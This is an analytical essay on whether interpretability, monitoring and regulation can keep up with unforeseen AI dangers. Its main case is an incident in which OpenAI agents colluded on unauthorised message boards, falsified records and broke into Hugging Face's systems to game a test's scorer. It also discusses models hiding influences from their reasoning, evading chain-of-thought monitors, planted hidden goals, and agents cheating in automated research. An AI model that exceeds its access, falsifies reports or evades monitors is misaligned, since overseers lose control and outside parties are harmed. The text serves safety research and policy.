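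METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automated scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. Many were working on tasks that had no such solution, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, and the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day.

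OpenAI's own account focuses more on the search for solutions, though it also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer. It lists four patterns behind the incident: cheating for a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The company believes the unauthorised communication arose from training that rewarded agents for working together through an approved tool. As with the flawed code, the models appear to have learned something broader than their developers intended.

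METR's conclusions have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so many records to examine that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved, and their work did not cover how it had acquired these habits in training.

### What surprised people, and who noticed

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she had wrong when she started. She expected a handful of agents, not hundreds, and only incidental contact between them. She assumed the agents wanted the answers. She did not expect them to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to go to such lengths to falsify records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined, though the falsifications it found were small trials.

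Cotra wrote the list after learning the facts, so nobody can score it as a set of forecasts. It is also a list of details, and she was not surprised by the general fact that AI agents would cheat on a test, because they had done so for years.

People at OpenAI had seen many of the details before July. The dates below come from its August account and the longer technical report published with it.

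| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another on a shared service during training | No response reported |
| Late May | Used the notes and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Used a message board during a hacking test | Staff investigated an alert, and the on-call team advised that the test need not stop |
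| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Security staff shut it down and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board |
| 8 July | Set up a new board and regained internet access | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access and disclosed an attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert and connected its agents to the attack |

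The victim therefore announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The managers who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although colleagues had seen one in May. Knowing more about the model's internals would not have solved that problem.

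OpenAI had systems that scan the agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on this test. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But after the incident, OpenAI improved the systems' ability to spot exactly this kind of behaviour, so the claim is little evidence of how well they would detect other unforeseen behaviour.

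When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computing environment had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also increased. Charting either trend at the time would have given reason for concern, even without an explanation of the model, though nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face from the chart.

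OpenAI's later experiments also show why examining a model alone may be misleading. Agents running the same model were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems in the hacking test when they worked with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. An accurate description of the model's tendencies would have to include the instructions and software it works with.

### A black swan or a grey one

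In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals. Its own figures give reason to doubt that this combination was rare. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI wanted its models to be persistent. The agents also set up message boards repeatedly, including at least two within hours of each other on 8 July.

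The general kind of failure was well known too. The same report calls such cheating a long-standing problem. OpenAI had published an example ten years earlier from a boat-racing game, in which an AI system went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Researchers had also long predicted that capable systems would seek access and resources their tasks did not require.

I would therefore call this kind of attack a grey swan, although almost nobody foresaw the details. The team that saw the message board in May had the least excuse for surprise. For security departments elsewhere, the attack was closer to a black swan, because many of them had assumed that a large, coordinated attack needs people to direct it. Barth and Schreft count an event as a black swan if it overturns such an assumption. OpenAI describes this attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents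 attacking without authorisation.

However, swans of either colour have extreme effects, and the effects of this incident were limited. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four of its private code repositories, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It is better evidence about how a disaster might begin than about how bad one would be. The notes in May were the type of small failure that Jin and Lee hope developers will learn from, but OpenAI did not learn from them in time.

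### Predictions made before training

Almost every explanation in this dispute came after the behaviour it explains, so even the accurate ones are weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen the behaviour. Predictions that researchers register before training and score afterwards would be much stronger evidence.

For its next model, a company could give two teams the same training plan and the same starting model. One team could study the model's internals, while the other could only run tests and extend trends. Each team would write down the probability that the trained model will show various behaviours, alone and in large groups, and could add others it thought of. An outsider would hold the predictions and not show them to the evaluators until they had tested the finished model.

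The teams could then be compared by their Brier scores. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If one team gave a behaviour a 60% chance and the other gave it 10%, and it appeared, they would score 0.16 and 0.81. Over many behaviours, this would show whether explaining a model's parts improves predictions about the whole.

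Some researchers have already followed parts of this procedure. As Nadaf notes, Betley and colleagues registered 48 of their test questions in advance, and Nadaf set limits beforehand on how far the persona directions could overlap with differences in writing style. Cotra predicted that within six months AI agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden, unauthorised operation inside an AI company. Her prediction would be hard to score because she did not say what would count as having this ability.

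The scores cover only listed behaviours, so the outsider would have to separately count any that were on neither team's list. Learning much from that count would take a long time. After ten training runs without a serious surprise, the chance of one in the next run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. At one run every six weeks, ten runs would also take more than a year, and by then the count might no longer apply.

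## Whether explanations stay reliable as AI improves

To find out whether explanations work, researchers can test them directly, which is faster than counting the surprises that each new model brings. They can check whether an explanation changes when the model changes, or whether someone who has read it can predict the model's next answer. They have tried such tests on each main family of explanation methods. The results matter more if AI builds its own successors, because every new system will need its own explanation.

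### Heatmaps that ignore the model

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for saliency maps, a type of feature attribution that highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most to a model's decision. In the first, they replaced a model's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the model has learned, so an explanation of its decisions should change. In the second, they trained a model on pictures with shuffled labels, so it could only memorise the labels.

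Some methods passed, but others, such as guided backpropagation, produced much the same heatmap for the ruined model as for the working one, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. An engineer who saw the outline of a bird could have wrongly concluded that the model was basing its output on the bird.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that some methods can fail even if they depend on the model. Their theorems, published in 2024, cover methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for a neutral baseline. It is linear if adding two models together also adds their scores. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, using these scores to predict how the model would respond to a slightly different input can be no better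 than guessing.

Suppose, for example, that two lenders' models use only an applicant's income, x. One model outputs x and the other outputs 4x − 3x². If her income is 1 and the baseline is 0, both outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness gives income an attribution of 1 in both models. If her income rises to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1 but the second's falls to 0.77. The applicant cannot tell from the attribution whether earning more would help her.

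Bilodeau and colleagues recommended deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model, then running it on changed inputs to find out. This is sensible, but it replaces explanation with testing, which works only for changes somebody has thought of.

Newer methods often combine the two. In *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems*, Arul Selvam and Tamije Selvy (2026) score words partly by masking or replacing them and seeing how the output changes. They report up to 15–20% better fidelity than methods based on attention weights, which show how much a model draws on each word. This is a weak baseline, since they describe attention weights as unfaithful. They also measure fidelity by adding and deleting words in the input being explained, which doesn't show whether the explanation holds for other inputs.

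### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features, had a setback in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether the features helped with a practical task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and included unfamiliar jailbreaks. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which learn from labelled examples how to weight all the numbers in an activation without first splitting it into features.

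The linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar types of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they were given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, which suggests the autoencoder discarded information about harmful intent.

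The features did help the team notice a flaw in its data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that by December the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods it could check on concrete safety tasks.

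The comparison was somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. A linear probe needs labelled examples of the danger, so people can only use it to look for dangers they already know about. An autoencoder might reveal a feature nobody was looking for, like the toxic persona OpenAI found in GPT-4o.

A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), is more damaging because it tests whether autoencoders find the right features at all. It used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. A feature that becomes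 active only before a catastrophe would be very rare, so this result supports ARC's worry that an autoencoder might never learn it.

Korznikov and colleagues then applied a check like Adebayo's to autoencoders for real language models. They held part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values and compared it with a fully trained one.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
| --- | --- | --- |
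| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Having features that people can interpret | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Not all the controls were completely random. In one, each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that was originally at right angles to it. Even so, a high score on these tests is not good evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses. Researchers need a random control for each claim, like the one in Nadaf's study of misaligned personas.

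### Audits of models with a planted flaw

Investigators can combine several imperfect methods. In the best-known test of this, which Amodei described in his 2025 essay, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the hidden goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

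This was a success, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the teams also got strong clues from searching the training data. The fourth team's failure is bad news for outside inspectors, who often have no more access than that team had.

Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of its attempts, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would include a correct answer about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to tell it apart from the wrong ones.

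Anthropic's experience with its own products has been less encouraging than the exercise. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking task that the model cannot solve without going outside the permitted targets. These tests should help catch the same behaviours if they recur, but this is another case of people writing tests after the behaviour had surprised them.

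### What models leave out of their reasoning

Anyone can read a model's chain of thought, but it may omit what determined the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

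*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using a hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, models rewarded during training for exploiting hints learned to do so but admitted it less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with publicly available weights. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates than smaller ones. In the two families with an older and a newer model, the rate was higher for the newer one, rising from 74.8% to 89.9% for DeepSeek and from 56.3% to 68.3% for Qwen.

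These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test but 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and that the model may have changed. Classifying the same answers with a second method, which began with a keyword search, raised the newer Qwen model's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. A company that changed its classifier between two models could therefore report a large improvement even if the newer model acknowledged hints no more often.

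The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that offered them improperly obtained information, but only 53.9% of those that appealed to an expert's opinion and 35.5% of those that appealed to the model's own earlier answer. This is mildly reassuring, because the models were most open about the influences closest to misconduct. They were much less open in their final answers than in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't, and in 11.8% neither did. People who see only the answer therefore miss most of the hints acknowledged in the reasoning.

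An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring if signs of dangerous behaviour tend to appear in it. A model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything about it, but it would find it harder to plan a break-in lasting several days without notes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing. The hint experiments may therefore exaggerate how much a monitor would miss in long tasks, although successful monitoring of those tasks depends on models continuing to need written reasoning.

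### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

For preventing harm, the most relevant test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a case they haven't seen. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
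2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, which differs in one or two details, such as the patient's age.
3. A second model predicts what the first will answer in the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it.
4. The first model answers the new case, and the researchers compare the predictions with its answer.

They then calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

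gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean they made predictions less accurate.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. They helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have access to some information about their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks.

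But even the best explanations left about two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five models making predictions got the new case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

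Current models' explanations are not obviously becoming less accurate, but there is no sign that they will improve automatically as models become more capable. In Qwen 3, a family of small models, explanations became steadily more useful as the models grew, but there was no clear trend among the leading companies' models. Allowing more reasoning did not help much either.

The test was also fairly easy, because each question had two possible answers, the new cases closely resembled the old ones, and the models had no reason to mislead anyone. Foreseeing a new kind of harm would require predictions about situations much less like the ones explained. Other researchers have begun to vary the design. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes human readers, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares models' own explanations with feature attributions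 put into words.

### A model that became harder to monitor

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also judged Astra to be better behaved than Sol overall, and called for auditing methods that examine more than the chain of thought.

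In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags would also have halved if both models had misbehaved equally often but monitors had caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 45% of Astra's. Such a large drop in detection is unlikely, because OpenAI's monitors examine actions as well as reasoning. But as monitoring gets worse, a low number of flags becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour.

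Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more work before it writes anything. The safety experts in the article worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

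Greater capability does not always make reasoning harder to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes small models whose reasoning became easier to monitor during ordinary reinforcement learning, without anyone training for this. However, gains in capability sometimes came with losses in monitorability, and reasoning about harder tasks was consistently harder to monitor. That is a problem if companies give each new model harder work than the last.

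Developers could train models to be easier to monitor, but this might only teach them to write reasoning that looks good. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by no longer writing about its misbehaviour, and it gets the same score either way. In its reinforcement learning experiments, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) takes the precaution of using one AI model to judge the reasoning during training and three different ones to monitor it in the evaluation. A model that had only learned to satisfy the training judge would find it harder to satisfy the other three, unless they all shared that judge's weaknesses.

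### What a line of successors adds

Self-improvement makes all these problems harder to manage. A map of one model's features or circuits may not apply to the next model, so investigators have to repeat much of their work, and they have less time to do it if new models arrive more often. A flaw can also pass from one generation to the next if a model helps to design its successor or writes training data for it.

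Even a small chance of missing a fault becomes serious over many generations. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of containing a dangerous fault that its developers fail to detect. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such fault in n generations is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% for ten generations and 64% for fifty. At one model every six weeks, fifty generations would take less than six years.

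The probability over ten generations rises from 18% to 28% if the chance starts at 2% but grows by a tenth with each generation as explanations fall behind. If a single blind spot accounts for the whole risk, the probability stays at 2% however many generations there are, but a company with that blind spot would have the same fault in every model.

The risk also depends on how long a fault lasts. If nobody ever finds an inherited fault, 64% of such lines of models will have one by the fiftieth generation. If each new round of checks has a 50% chance of finding and removing it, only about 4% will have a fault at any given time. Checking again for old faults could therefore greatly reduce the risk, provided the new checks don't miss the same faults as the old ones.

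In June 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, made a broader version of this argument in "A narrowing window to understand AI", published in *Science*. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they warn that people understand less and less about AI while AI understands more and more about people, including their fears and need to belong. If so, a system could become better at giving explanations that people find convincing while people become worse at checking them.

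The measurements so far are mixed. Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, but the newer models in the two families Young tested were more open about hints, and the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' test showed no clear trend among the most advanced models. The argument that the chance to understand AI is shrinking therefore rests more on the speed of development, which leaves less time to study each model, than on proof that each model is harder to explain than the last.

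### AI that does the safety research

The strongest reply to Horvitz and West is that if AI can speed up the development of new models, it may also speed up the work of understanding them and making them safe. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* introduced an AI agent that repairs safety failures in language models with little human help. The next month, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* asked whether models that help to build their successors could speed up alignment research in a similar way.

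A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix ten known problems in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to two days. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the results. The researchers also tested fixes on a benchmark the agents never saw, to check that they were general.

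The best methods reduced all ten problems and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the ideas of 28 human safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers had submitted ideas for. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

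The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the results, which the human researchers could not, and because the best of about 150 attempts will look good partly by luck. The fixes also reduced the ability to follow detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the experiment's safeguard because it could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points.

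In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a set of simulated conversations to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A weaker model can therefore do useful safety work on a stronger one, at least when the two are close in ability.

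But this research fixes problems that people can already measure, and it doesn't explain why a model behaves as it does. Chen and colleagues list unknown failures first among the risks of automated alignment, because the agents need a benchmark to improve against. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, since some failures may appear only after days of work and need many long runs to study. Their results are good evidence that AI can help with grey swans, but little evidence of whether it can help with black swans.

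### Who checks the automated researchers

The August experiment also tested one way to check AI agents' explanations of their own research. Before seeing any results, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not change the paper afterwards. One AI monitor read the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the description was wrong or left out something important. This check is stricter than most human papers receive. It is also easier than checking an explanation of a neural network, because a monitor can read a program line by line but cannot read a model's weights that way.

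A later review found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, the agent had run the same method again, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it disguised a forbidden plan or copied the format of a test. None of the methods the researchers reported as their best involved cheating.

However, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so a weakness in that model could have affected all three steps. The 39 cases also include only the cheating that the monitors caught. The researchers could estimate how much they missed by secretly planting known examples. If the monitors caught 40 out of 50 planted examples, they probably missed about a fifth of the real cases too, which would put the true number near 49. This method works only if the real cases resemble the planted ones, so it could not reliably estimate how many new kinds of cheating were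 missed.

Adding more agents may not solve the problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises research in which teams of AI agents found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of individual agents. Gumbau Mezquita's point that every supervisor needs a supervisor also applies here, and a person at the end of the chain would have time to examine only a small sample of the work.

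A person who cannot follow an explanation can still partly check it by using it to predict what the model will do, or having an AI system make the prediction, and then seeing whether the prediction comes true. This test would reveal explanations that are mistaken, vague or merely persuasive, which are common enough among current models to make it worthwhile. It would miss a model that behaves as its explanation implies only while it is being tested.

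### A test to repeat for every new model

To settle this part of the dispute, researchers would need to test whether explanations predict unseen behaviour as well for each new model as they did for the last. Mayne and colleagues' method comes closest to this test, but they applied it only once, to models available at about the same time. A developer could run it on every new model, including those it uses only internally, and publish how much the explanations improved predictions each time.

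The method would have to stay the same from one model to the next. If the models that make the predictions improve, the gain in accuracy from explanations may change even if the explanations are no better, so the developer should keep the old prediction models as a reference. With 7,000 pairs of cases and an accuracy of around 80%, the standard error is about half a percentage point, or 0.7 points for the difference between two models, if the pairs are independent. A fall of two points would therefore be noticeable. It would also be a large loss, since explanations improved accuracy by only 4 to 11 points in the original study.

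The cases would also have to get harder. Questions about heart disease and trolley problems are a reasonable start, but developers also need to test whether an explanation still works when an agent has spent days on a task, cannot finish it honestly, or is one of hundreds of copies exchanging messages. Outsiders should choose some of these cases, and the developer should keep all of them secret until the explanations are final. If the gain held steady on such cases over several generations, that would be good reason to think explanation can keep pace with self-improvement. If the gain fell, developers would have a measurable reason to slow down before a disaster happened.

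## Whether guidelines and laws can act on dangers nobody foresaw

Lawmakers can forbid companies to release an AI model that helps people make nerve gas because they know what nerve gas is, but they cannot forbid a harm that nobody has thought of. The central definition in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), for example, covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers can still regulate how much power a system has, who inspects it, who hears about its failures and who pays for the damage.

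*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines British and EU rules and finds that they all assume companies can assess the risks of what they do, humans make the decisions, and companies can give reasons for those decisions. An AI agent that chooses its own way to reach a goal undermines all three assumptions. The knowledge needed to assess risks is also split between companies. A developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while a bank that uses the model knows how it uses it but not the weaknesses.

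### Reports and inspections

When companies must report incidents, the government learns what has gone wrong without lawmakers having to predict it. The most useful reports are about small failures that precede large ones. American pilots, for example, can report near misses to NASA in confidence, and they usually avoid penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly.

The wording of a disclosure duty determines what regulators hear about. Reed, Austria and colleagues note that British financial firms that outsource their computing must make suppliers disclose "any development that may have a material impact" on their work. This wording covers developments that no regulator has listed. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of AI agents to resist such terms, because nobody can say what the agents might do.

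Outside auditors can look for problems that a company has missed or would rather not find. They need access to internal records, and they will miss a new danger if they only work through a list of known ones. Annual audits can also come too late, since a company that releases a model every six weeks will release eight or nine between audits.

Both duties can discourage companies from looking for faults. Reed, Austria and colleagues point out that when a company monitors its system, a regulator can produce documents showing that the company knew about a fault, instead of asking whether it should have known. A rule that reduced penalties for faults a company reported promptly would weaken the incentive not to look.

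### Stopping conditions and limits

A stopping condition is an event, chosen in advance, that requires a company to halt a system. The event can be a departure from the plan, so the company doesn't need to specify a harm. For example, a company could stop any test in which an agent contacts a computer outside the permitted network, whatever the agent's reason. A binding rule like this would have overridden OpenAI's on-call team, which advised after the alert of 27 June 2026 that the hacking test did not need to stop.

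Such a rule also causes false alarms. If each of 10,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance per day of breaking it harmlessly, the company will have to stop about ten times a day, and its engineers will soon want to relax the rule.

Limiting an AI agent's access reduces the harm it can do, even through behaviour nobody foresaw. Reed, Austria and colleagues conclude that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is not enough, and that companies must use technical means to restrict which decisions it can make. These restrictions also make the agent less useful.

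Limits on scale usually depend on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. This number is easy to check and isn't tied to any particular danger, but it is a poor guide to ability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many thresholds fail to account for reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training. Algorithms also improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a quarter of its previous level each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, below the thresholds in both California and the EU. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models will also exceed those thresholds.

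Ball would regulate companies instead of models. The rules would cover a leading developer's research practices and everything it builds, including models it uses only internally. This approach suits self-improving AI better, because a system that helps design its successor can cause trouble long before anyone sells it.

### Liability and insurance

Someone who has suffered harm can sue without having predicted it. But under the law of negligence, a company usually has to pay only if it failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Reed, Austria and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can explain the system. Oddly, then, a company that understands its model well becomes liable for more harms, because it can foresee more of them.

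Strict liability doesn't depend on foresight, so it avoids this problem, but it still fails when the damage exceeds what the company owns. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whom Ball cites, has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an accident causes $1 million of damage, and accidents like it have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster instead. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million, so a court could add that amount to the damages. The prospect of a penalty it could still pay would give the company a reason to prevent the disaster. However, the court would have to estimate the probability of the disaster, which is the hardest number to find.

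Insurers have the same difficulty. If the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the fair premium could be anything from $100,000 to $10 million. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made it hard for vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care centres to get insurance at all. If a law required AI companies to insure themselves against catastrophe and no insurer would offer a policy, the law would amount to a ban. Lawmakers might want a ban, but they should make that decision openly.

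### Kolt's five principles

The legal scholar Noam Kolt proposed a way to combine such rules in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). He argues that companies have little incentive to prevent harm that is spread across society, and that early proposals in the United States and the EU focused on immediate problems such as biased decisions. He offers five principles for "algorithmic preparedness".

The first is anticipation, which means that regulators should try to prevent large-scale harm before it happens. Kolt imagines attackers starting a war by exploiting a flaw in the AI that controls aviation infrastructure, a harm that no payment could make up for. He recognises that regulators face the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what is wrong with it, but society depends on it by the time the harm is clear. To get information earlier, governments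 could measure the most advanced systems themselves, require developers to report on them, or protect and reward whistleblowers.

Diversification means using rules that are unlikely to fail together. A government could make chip manufacturers vet their customers, subsidise safety research, and restrict what users can do with the most powerful models. It could also have several regulators, so that one agency's mistake does not affect everything. Kolt noticed in 2024 that there was a database for incidents involving AI products but nothing similar for incidents during research and development, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began.

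The principle of scalability requires regulation to keep working as AI systems become more numerous and more complex. Kolt argues, for example, against requiring human oversight of every important decision, which becomes impractical when systems make millions of them. He would invest in automated auditing instead. Automated auditing is probably unavoidable, although an auditor built on a similar model may share the system's blind spots.

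Experimentation means testing rules the way researchers test medicines. Kolt describes a scheme that pays people to find flaws in high-risk systems. Officials would randomly assign participants to different rewards and see which rewards produced the best reports. They would then secretly plant some flaws and count how many the participants found. Few governments test rules this way, but doing so would reveal useless rules before a disaster happened.

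The last principle, recalibrating risk, gives more weight to worst cases when regulators compare costs and benefits. Kolt draws on Sunstein's account of the maximin rule, which tells regulators to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that light regulation brings a benefit of 100 if all goes well and a loss of 1,000 if it doesn't, while strict regulation brings a benefit of 60 or a loss of 50. If the chance of the bad outcome is 1%, light regulation is better on average, with an expected benefit of 89 compared with 58.9. If the chance is 10%, strict regulation is better, with an expected benefit of 49 compared with an expected loss of 10. Regulators who follow maximin would choose strict regulation without knowing the chance, which is why Sunstein considers the rule suitable only when nobody can estimate probabilities.

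Regulators applying maximin still need to know roughly how bad each outcome could be, and a black swan can be worse than any outcome they have considered. Kolt's examples of black swans include COVID-19 and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but some experts had warned about both, which makes them grey swans. His first and last principles work best for dangers of this kind. Diversification and experimentation depend less on knowing what the danger is.

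### Guidelines and company promises

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Unusually, NIST asks organisations to have procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk once they identify it. It also advises them to stop development safely when a system presents catastrophic risks, until they can manage those risks. This is sound advice, but the framework is voluntary.

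Companies have made more specific promises and later changed them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published risk reports and plans for improving safety.

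Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, since a pause by one company may just let a less careful one overtake it. But the exception applies when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to take shortcuts on safety. To apply a stopping condition that depends on competitors' progress, a company must also measure that progress accurately, and even METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to measure the pace at one company.

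In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should make a safety case before a training run continues. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, so critics would not have to name a danger. It would also apply before release, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. However, developers writing a safety case can overlook a danger as easily as a regulator can, and the proposal would achieve little if they judged their own arguments.

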